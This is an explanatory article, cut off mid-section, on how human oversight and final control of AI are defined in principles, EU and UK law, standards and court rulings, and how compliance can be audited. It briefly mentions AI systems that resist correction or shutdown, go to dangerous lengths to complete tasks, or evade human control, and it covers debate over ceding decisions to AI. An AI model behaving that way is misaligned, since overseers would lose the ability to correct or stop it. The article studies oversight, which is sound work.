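# Human Oversight and Final Control in AI Standards and Regulation, and How Compliance Can Be Audited

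## From a principle to something an auditor can check

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people assigned by an organisation monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Laws, technical standards and company codes call for it, and many also require that humans keep final authority over AI and that AI not deceive or manipulate anyone. In September 2026, L. Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer and president emeritus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised these demands in five short principles. He published them in The Boston Globe and then in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), as possible parts of a "moral floor" for AI: humanity keeps ultimate authority, and AI systems do not evade human oversight, deceive, do harm or exploit vulnerable people.

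Reif objects to the length of the documents meant to govern AI. The large AI developers publish constitutions, specifications and principles for their models, legislators draft their own, and few people outside the field read any of it. He thinks a breach of a long document is hard to spot, whereas everyone knew at once when somebody had broken a biblical commandment. He does not expect a short list to replace regulation or technical safety work, and he is content for the details to come later. We can still test the idea that a short rule makes a breach obvious by imagining an inspector who takes the list into a company. The company might be a bank that has bought software to score loan applicants. The software gives each applicant a number, and a loan officer sees that number when approving or refusing the loan.

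To check ultimate authority, the inspector would ask who can override a score (replace or disregard it in a particular case), who can switch the tool off, and whether anyone has ever done either. Suppose she finds that an officer may override a refusal only with a manager's signature, that no manager has approved an override this year, and that the head of lending could withdraw the tool tomorrow. The head of lending then has ultimate authority over the tool, but perhaps nobody has it over the decision on an individual applicant. The inspector can't tell from Reif's line whether the bank has broken it, because the line doesn't specify who must have authority or over which decisions.

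The line on evading oversight makes sense only if someone has set up oversight. Once the inspector knows which scores the bank meant its officers to review, she can compare how many of them the tool issued with how many reached an officer. If 200 never reached an officer, the software may be the cause, or a manager may have switched the review off to clear a backlog. Reif addresses his commandments to the AI, but an authority can only fine or instruct a person or an organisation, so a legal duty has to fall on one of those.

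To check for deception, she could compare the reasons in the refusal letters with the factors that lowered the scores. A mismatch would show that applicants received false explanations, but not that anyone meant to mislead them. Legal instruments differ on whether intent matters. To check for exploitation, she would need to know who counts as vulnerable and have data on outcomes, such as whether the tool steers people already in arrears towards the most expensive loans.

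Harm is the hardest of the five to inspect. Refusing a loan hurts an applicant who needed the money, and approving one may hurt an applicant who cannot repay. Unless someone decides which harms count, a lender breaks a rule against harm either way. European Union (EU) law regulates risk instead. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

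Reif's list may well give citizens a common way of objecting, as he intends. An inspector also needs to know who owes the duty, when it applies, and what record would reveal a breach.

### How a principle gains force

That detail usually comes in stages, each supplied by different people. The table follows one principle down to the bank. In the table, a "control" is a procedure or technical feature that an organisation sets up to meet a duty.

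| Stage | Who acts | Does it bind? | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Individuals, companies, governments | Not by itself | "People make our lending decisions" |
| Law | Legislatures | Yes, on the parties it names | People must be able to oversee the tool effectively |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | No, but following it can bring a legal advantage | A method for choosing and testing oversight measures |
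| Internal controls | The companies that make and use the tool | On staff, through company rules | An officer reviews every refusal before the letter goes out |
| Records | Software and staff | Where a law or contract requires them | Time, software version, score, officer's decision |
| Audit | Internal or outside auditors, public authorities | Depends on the auditor's powers | A comparison of sampled refusals with the duty |

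The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed law of this kind. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms (Langer, Lazar and Baum, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in the Act, including importers and distributors. Two of the six matter most for oversight.

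The provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the tool for itself, it would be both, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use". The distinction determines who is responsible for a failure. The provider is probably at fault if the screen offers no way to override a score. If the screen does offer one but the bank gives its officers no time to use it, the inspector should question the bank.

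The Act's strict requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in categories where a failure could seriously damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Euronews (2025) lists assessing loan applications, analysing CVs and evaluating school exams among the high-risk uses. Providers of these systems must meet requirements including those on risk management, data, logging, accuracy, cybersecurity and, under Article 14, human oversight.

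As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet bind the bank's supplier. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable. Its preamble cites late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. For uses such as lending, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

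### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A delay in technical documents could hold up a law because the law leaves so much to them. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers that word. According to the European Ombudsman (the office that investigates maladministration in EU institutions), EU product laws have followed this pattern since 1985, setting out "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to European standards.

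The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards describes how they are made. The Commission sends a request to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, set up in 2021, drafts the text with experts from industry, society and academia, who apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. An annex to the standard maps each legal requirement to the clauses that deal with it.

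Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means public authorities must treat its system as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof onto the authorities. If a harmonised standard required providers to test the override function with a certain number of trained users, and the bank's supplier had done so, the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on the market) would have to demonstrate that the tool does not comply with the law. Without the standard, the supplier would have to make its own case that the tool complies.

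The presumption has limits. It holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" a requirement, in the words of Article 40 as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces them. It attaches to the provider's system, so it does not vouch for how the bank's officers use the tool. And a standard can confer it only by setting requirements. Documents that contain nothing but guidance do not qualify, as the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* points out. (The JRC, or Joint Research Centre, is the Commission's own research service.)

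The presumption currently covers a small part of the Act. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after its reference appeared in the Official Journal. In late October the Parliament's researchers listed the rest as still in development. The bank's supplier could therefore comply fully with the only harmonised standard and still gain no presumption that anyone can effectively oversee its tool.

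Who writes these documents matters because a committee's choice of test may settle in practice what "effectively" means. The Commission's request called for small companies and civil society to take part alongside large industry, but it is less clear whether outsiders can follow the work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

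Langer and colleagues warn, however, that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can claim afterwards that whatever it did was the best option. The JRC wants requirements precise enough to verify and warns against large numbers of abstract ones.

### Testing, certification and audit

Before the tool goes on sale, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Depending on the case, either the provider or a notified body, which is an officially recognised outside organisation, carries out the assessment. People often call this whole process "having the AI audited", which conflates several activities that examine different things.

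Testing measures how the system performs. An engineer might run the scoring tool on ten thousand old applications where the bank knows who repaid, and count how often the score predicted the wrong outcome. This gives error rates for that version of the software on that data, but no information about the loan officers.

Certification of a management system covers an organisation's policies, its division of responsibilities, and how it handles changes and complaints. The best-known standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. A company that holds a certificate has shown a certifier that it runs its AI work in an orderly way. The certificate does not establish that a particular scoring tool is accurate or that it meets the AI Act. The European Commission ordered a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match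 those of the quality management system in the Act. According to the JRC, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act is about risks to individuals. A borrower who defaults is a risk to the bank's objectives. A reliable applicant whom the tool wrongly turns down may lose a home, with little harm to the bank.

EN 18286 is closer to the law than ISO/IEC 42001, but both are standards for organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, life cycle control, documentation and consistency. EN 18286 leaves the test of human oversight to another standard.

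An audit of a duty checks whether a named party met one obligation over a given period. Suppose the bank must have an officer review every refusal before the letter goes out. The auditor samples refusals from, say, the first half of the year and looks for the officer's entry and its time. They might find that 12 of 300 letters went out before any review. A bank can fail this audit even if it is certified and its tool is accurate, and it can pass with a poor tool, because the obligation concerns the review and not the quality of the scores.

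Such audits depend on the records someone chose to keep. The JRC expects the logging standard to set a minimum for every high-risk system, such as times, software versions, and users' actions and decisions, and to specify how providers choose which other events to log. If the tool records the final decision but not the score the officer saw, an auditor cannot later tell whether the officer departed from that score.

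### Whether a control exists and whether it works

Even a complete set of records may not show whether a control works. Auditors distinguish a control's design, which is whether the arrangement on paper could do its job, from its operation, which is whether it did that job in practice. For example, an auditor can confirm in a minute that the scoring tool has a stop button. Finding out whether the button brings the tool to a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system causes no unacceptable harm, takes a trial. Pending applications should go to an officer rather than be refused by default. Inspecting the software can't establish whether the officer would press the button when needed.

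The review of refusals raises the same difficulty, but it is harder to see. Suppose the log shows that officers reviewed all 1,000 refusals in March and overrode none. The tool may have made no mistakes, or the officers may have accepted whatever was on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias. The log would look the same either way. Very short review times would be suspicious, but telling the two explanations apart requires cases where the right answer is known beforehand.

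Langer and colleagues describe a choice between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but it mostly provides evidence that controls exist. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the decisions that need overriding. This provides evidence of how oversight works in operation, but it is expensive and requires people trained in psychology or user research. The results also may not carry over from lending to hiring, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the software or staff change.

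This position paper reports no trials of its own. It suggests combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That trigger looks too weak, because a bank whose officers approve everything can still tick every box, and its clear result would not prompt an empirical test.

The JRC goes further and expects the oversight standard to set criteria for testing whether the measures reduce risk, with human participants where necessary. But the standard is for providers, and a software company can test its screen only on people it recruits. Evidence about how the bank's officers use the screen on a busy afternoon has to come from the bank.

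The wording of the law determines how much of this evidence an auditor can demand. According to the preamble of the July 2026 regulation, the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, and the legislators replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. An auditor could previously ask whether the bank's loan officers understood the scoring tool, but the bank can now answer with a list of the courses it offered.

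## What it means for a human to have the final say

The inspector who visited the bank found that the head of lending could withdraw the scoring tool, but that perhaps nobody could change the outcome for a single applicant. Whether people have the final say there depends on what "final say" means, and lawmakers, standards writers and companies use it and similar phrases ("ultimate authority", "meaningful control", "human in the loop") to mean at least five different things.

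Having the final say can mean several things. A person may make each decision, as when a loan officer reads the file, looks at the score, and approves or refuses the loan. A person may only be able to override the system, whose decision stands unless someone steps in. A person may be able to stop the system so that it makes no more decisions. A person may be accountable for the result and have to explain it, pay for it or resign over it. A society may also decide, through its legislature, courts and regulators, whether anyone uses AI for a given purpose.

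An organisation can have one of these without the others. If the bank lets the tool send refusals on its own, and an officer looks at a case only when the applicant complains, the officers can override the tool but do not take the decisions. If instead an officer signs every letter but bank policy forbids any departure from the score, a human takes each decision, at least on paper, but cannot override the tool.

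Stopping the tool is a separate power from reversing its decisions. If the head of lending withdraws the tool tomorrow, the applicants it turned down today still have no loan. The power to stop it can also become hard to use, even if nobody formally takes it away. A bank that has let go the staff who used to assess applications by hand can switch the tool off only by ceasing to lend, and few heads of lending would do that on a suspicion.

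A person can be responsible for a system's results without having any power over the system. For example, a director can sign a yearly statement accepting responsibility for every loan decision even if nobody at the lender can correct one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

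Society's authority is just as independent of the rest. A parliament can ban AI credit scoring even if no bank employee can alter a score, and a bank may have careful officers and a working stop button even if its country's legislature has never considered whether lenders should use such tools.

The inspector would need different evidence for each kind of control. She would use decision records and staff permissions to check whether people make the decisions and can override the system, a trial to check whether they can stop it, and contracts and job descriptions to check who is accountable. If a rule requires "human control" without specifying which kind, she has to choose her own test, and the bank can point to whichever kind it already has.

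### Six texts on human control

Governments, companies or both stand behind each of the six texts in the table below, but none of them is binding law.

A Chinese national committee for cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Australia's government published ten voluntary "guardrails" for organisations in 2024, the fifth of which concerns human control.

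The other two are recent and come largely from industry. Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft Humanist Code of Conduct for its own AI models in September 2026, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). The ten Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland that same month. The Ditchley Foundation, a British policy organisation, ran the confidential talks that followed and announced the outcome on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

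| Text | Wording on control | Kind of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Framework 2.0 | Humans keep "the final decision-making authority"; circuit breakers and one-click control | Deciding or overriding; stopping | Official guidance |
| OECD principles | Systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | Overriding; stopping | Non-binding recommendation to governments |
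| UNESCO recommendation | AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" | Answering; society's authority; deciding, in matters of life and death | Non-binding recommendation to governments |
| Australia's guardrail 5 | "human control or intervention in an AI system" | Overriding or stopping | Voluntary |
| Microsoft's draft code | Humans retain meaningful control; the AI never resists correction or shutdown | Stopping and correcting | Company draft, not yet in use |
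| Dumfries House Principles | "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" | Answering | Voluntary |

China's phrase sounds like the strongest of the six. Read literally, it would require a person to make every decision, which is not expected of systems such as spam filters. The measures that accompany it are mainly ways to stop the system. One-click control lets an operator intervene immediately. A circuit breaker, if the term has its usual engineering meaning, stops the system automatically when it crosses a limit that a person set beforehand. A company could install both without anyone ever deciding or overriding an individual case.

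China has a binding rule about individual cases in a different text, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Article 24 lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and refuse a decision that an organisation makes by automated means alone.

The OECD provides for overriding or decommissioning a system only when it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour, and then only "as appropriate". A scoring tool that works as its makers intended but turns down a reliable applicant because of her postcode may not meet that condition unless someone counts the refusal as undue harm.

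Of the six, only UNESCO explicitly addresses giving control away. It says people may choose to rely on AI because it works better, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". Final control in this sense is the power to delegate, and people can keep it even if a system runs for years without anyone intervening. UNESCO adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions. It also extends oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight", which is close to society's authority over whether anyone uses the system.

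Australia's guardrail calls for human control or intervention, so an organisation that can intervene satisfies it without controlling the system from day to day. The guardrail has also lost some of its standing. In October 2025 the country's National AI Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six recommended practices, one of which is to maintain human control, and that December the government set aside its plan to make similar guardrails compulsory for high-risk uses.

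Microsoft's draft differs from the rest because it governs the model's behaviour rather than an organisation's conduct. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the company's AI would also have to communicate in ways humans can understand and treat any breach of the code as a failure. The last requirement is aimed at systems that go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. An AI that never resists shutdown can be stopped, but only if somebody notices the problem and has permission to act. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code. Woollacott reports that a revised version, due towards the end of 2026, will guide development from 2027.

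The draft is also unclear about which humans should have "meaningful control". In its earlier essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI wrote of keeping "humanity in control". But humanity, Microsoft, and the customer can want different things. If a customer tells a model to keep running and Microsoft tells it to stop, a rule in favour of human control does not settle which of them the model should obey.

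The Dumfries House Principles are mostly about accountability for results. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), a report in Ghana's New Statesman, lists all ten headings. The two closest to a claim about control are the one on accountability and one under which power "should not be unaccountable". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) paraphrases the accountability principle as humans retaining responsibility for the most consequential decisions. A company could meet that principle by naming an executive as responsible for a system that no one can override.

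Some people at the launch went further than the headings. George Osborne of OpenAI spoke of ensuring "that people are always in control", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned against building an autonomous entity "that we risk ceding control to". The detail beneath the headings also goes a little further. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, describes a practical implication that would let people appeal to a human wherever AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about them, for instance in medicine, the courts, schooling or security. A human could then override the decision, but only after it was made and at the request of the person affected.

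Nobody checks whether companies follow any of this, and it isn't certain that any company has formally committed to it. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites a report that no firm signed, and that royal sources called the companies' part "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gives a more practical reading in the foundation's announcement. He wants clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, which an auditor could check.

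### When a human decision counts in law

In data protection law, a person's rights can depend on whether a human really took a decision, so courts have had to be more exact about this than the drafters of principles. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

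The word "solely" is difficult to interpret in Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If an officer's glance at the screen were enough to take a decision outside the article, a bank could avoid the article by having someone glance at each decision. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities warned that organisations cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. On their reading, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. The test of meaningful human involvement comes from this reading, and is used to judge whether a person really took part in a decision or only approved a machine's.

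The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a private German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it made no decisions itself because the lenders made them. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

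In December 2023 the Court of Justice held (case C-634/21) that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. They also reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, the applicant would have no effective way to find out why the loan was refused, because the person at the lender who formally decided often could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, would not have to.

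So a human signature at the end of a process does not show who or what made the decision. The court did not hold that the role of a lender's employee is irrelevant, and it gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that follows low scores 99 times in 100 clearly meets that description, but it is harder to say whether one that follows them 70 times in 100 does. To be safe, a lender would need evidence that its staff weigh other things, such as refusals and approvals that went against the score, with reasons. The bank in the earlier example runs its tool in-house, so the score and the decision do not come from separate companies, but the inspector can still ask whether its officers or the tool made the decision.

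The Court of Justice returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. Without such an explanation, the right to contest a decision is of little use, because the person does not know what to dispute.

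Dutch courts have looked more closely at the humans involved. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the ride-hailing company runs much of its international business, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, that a specialist team then investigated, and that it closed an account only if two employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this defence and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

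The court of appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, nor shown that they had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The district judges had treated the existence of a procedure with two human reviewers per case as enough, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers did. Auditors draw the same distinction between a control's design and its operation, and here it changed the result. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the appeal ruling.

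The court of appeal decided two companion cases on the same day, both about what companies must tell drivers. In Uber's case, it held that the automated matching of drivers with passengers could affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22, which the district court had denied. Ola, an Indian competitor then operating in Britain, used software that deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classed a ride as invalid. The district court had already found in 2021 that no human was involved between the classification and the deduction. The appeal judges also required Ola to explain its fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Disclosing the logic gives drivers some means of contesting the results, but the court did not require a human to match every driver with every passenger, so the companies could leave that to software.

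The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this point took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, as in credit scoring. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it let ministers specify by regulation which arrangements qualify.

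The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. The EU rule is in principle a prohibition with exceptions. In the UK, organisations may now let machines alone make most significant decisions, as long as they provide safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. So a British bank whose officers only rubber-stamp the score for an ordinary loan has not necessarily acted unlawfully, but it has broken the law if it never offered the safeguards because it believed its officers' involvement was meaningful.

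Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same phrase in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report of 14 September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee reasoned that the "mere presence" of a person does not make involvement meaningful, because a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply a product of the system's output. The committee's concerns include protection from discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, all of which are weakened if human review is not meaningful. Its non-binding recommendations to the government are an AI bill, an independent statutory oversight body, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a ban on very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control.

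The Dutch judges did not require this much independence. An Uber reviewer could be well qualified and have full authority to keep an account open, yet still start every case from the software's accusation. To satisfy the committee, an organisation would probably need some evidence that its reviewers can form their own view, such as a first opinion recorded before they see the score.

Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. He proposes three tests of whether human involvement is substantive: controllability, authority and contestability. His discussion suggests that controllability would cover whether the reviewer can technically intervene, gets the right information early enough,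 and understands how the system can fail. Authority would cover whether the organisation's rules and habits let the reviewer disagree with the system. Contestability would cover whether the person affected knows that AI played a part, is given reasons, and has an effective way to challenge the decision.

Crick argues that unless controllability, authority and contestability are all present, a human in the loop can hide the fact that the decision has been delegated to the machine. At the bank, an officer whose overrides need a manager's signature may have controllability without much authority. If the refusal letter does not mention the tool, the applicant lacks contestability, however good the officer is. The three tests fit overriding best, and they include the affected person, whom most of the six texts leave out. They are less good at detecting an officer who has the tools and permission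 to override, and whose decisions can be appealed, but who agrees with the machine out of habit.

### A brake, a payment filter and an agreeable official

A car's automatic emergency brake, now mandatory in every new car in the EU, operates without a human decision. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres each second, and a driver may need a second or more to react. Requiring a person to make or approve each braking decision would therefore defeat the device's purpose.

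Yet people do have the final say over the brake in several other senses. The United Nations regulation for these systems requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing hard on the accelerator. An inattentive driver will not use this override, and it is almost unusable in the fraction of a second before a crash. Manufacturers are responsible for defects. Regulators decide in advance what the brake must do and whether cars may have it, with test results and as much time as they need.

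In a 2018 account that Crick summarises, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. A system should respond to the relevant human reasons, which they call tracking, and its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A well-tested brake can meet both conditions without anyone deciding in the moment. The account works less well where people disagree about the relevant reasons. Nearly everyone wants the car to stop before it hits a pedestrian, but a bank and an applicant may disagree about what should count against a loan.

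Suppose a payments company's fraud filter blocks 3,000 payments an hour. If a proper review takes two minutes, the company needs 100 people reviewing without a pause to keep up, and most customers would prefer a quick automatic answer to waiting in a queue. With ten reviewers, each has 12 seconds per payment, so the company cannot accurately claim that a human decides every block.

Overriding is more realistic. The filter blocks the payment, the customer objects, and a person with authority to release the money reviews the case. Whether that is enough depends on the harm done while the customer waits. A delayed online purchase is a nuisance, but someone whose deposit on a flat is delayed may lose the flat, and a block of that kind might well count as a significant decision under Article 22. The company can have reviewers start with the cases where a delay would do the most harm. It also needs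 someone to watch the totals, because reviewers who see one complaint at a time may miss a faulty update that blocks every payment from one country. A fault like that is a reason to stop the filter, and it is the kind of fault for which the EU AI Act requires a stop function, where appropriate, in high-risk systems.

The official who always agrees with the score is the opposite case to the brake. The official has time, signs every decision and could refuse to follow the machine, so final control inside the organisation appears to be present in all its meanings. But as with the bank's 1,000 refusals in March, the agreement alone does not show whether the official was checking.

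If the tool's error rate is known, it can help show whether an official who always agrees with the tool is really checking it. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the official has agreed with all 400 of its scores, about 20 of which were wrong. An official with a one-half chance of catching each error would have about a one in a million chance of missing all 20. The record would then be strong evidence that the official was not really checking, or could not tell a wrong score from a right one. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the same record is little evidence of either, because the 400 scores probably contained no errors. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the official has information that would reveal them, which an official who sees only the score does not have.

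The law would probably treat such a decision as automated whatever the official's motives. In the SCHUFA judgment, "draws strongly" describes the relation between score and outcome, and the Dutch appeal judges required the company to show that its reviewers did something. The organisation may still have reasons to keep the official. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in such systems may correct errors, provide a justification, give others someone to hold accountable, or slow the process down. An official who never disagrees can serve all of these purposes except correcting errors, so it would be misleading to present that official to applicants or an auditor as a check on the tool.

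### Whether people should hand decisions over

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An Axios article, *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), had reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

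Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

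Supporters of giving a system the final say argue that if it makes fewer mistakes than the people who would check it, overruling it is more likely to do harm than good, and insisting on a human decision loses money or lives. The emergency brake shows that this argument is sometimes right. Opponents can reply that people want more than accuracy from a decision. They also want someone who can justify it, and they want to be able to change the goal, which a record of accuracy on the old goal does not guarantee. Delegation may also be hard to reverse once the people who knew how to do the work have gone.

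Amodei's distinction removes much of the apparent disagreement. People can delegate individual decisions while keeping the power to stop the system and the authority to decide its purpose. UNESCO's wording allows this in limited contexts. But the line between performing a task and governing is not always clear. An AI that assesses one disability benefit claim is performing a task, but if it assesses every claim in the country, it is applying public policy to millions of people, perhaps with interpretations that no minister chose. Human control then depends on whether people can still take the power back without consequences they would be unwilling to accept, which a formal right to switch the system off does not guarantee.

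Diplomats have struggled with the same ambiguity over autonomous weapons, where the decision is whether to kill someone. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

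The wording on humans is also unsettled. A working draft from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners have long asked for meaningful human control, while US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two differ because a commander can exercise judgement by choosing a weapon, an area and a time limit, and then have no control over which target the weapon strikes. The British government has used a weaker term. According to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the government's policy treats as unacceptable any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners welcomed the acceptance of a limit, but "involvement" could cover anything from approving each strike to having programmed the weapon months before.

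States have found it easier to be definite about nuclear weapons. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a non-binding blueprint from a series of international summits on military AI, calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers both the advice a leader receives and the order that follows. A president who alone can order a launch, but has only four minutes and one AI-generated warning to go on, has the final say only in the limited sense that the loan officer who sees only the score does.

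## The oversight duty in the EU AI Act and its draft standard

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The Act does not explicitly require that humans have the final say, and nobody has to make or approve each decision except in one kind of biometric identification. Article 26 requires the deployer to put suitable people in charge of the oversight. In the bank's case, the software supplier has to deliver a scoring tool that loan officers can oversee, and the bank has to assign suitable officers to oversee it. Neither duty applies before December 2027, and the European standard that is meant to detail Article 14's requirements is still a draft.

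### What the provider must build

Article 14 begins with a general requirement that providers design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them for as long as they are in use. A scoring tool that displayed only the word "refuse", with no way to enter a different answer, would probably fail this requirement however accurate it was.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the provider knows that busy lenders tend to let the tool refuse low scorers automatically, it has to allow for that habit even if its manual forbids it. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. So a provider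 can't offer human review as a substitute for meeting those requirements.

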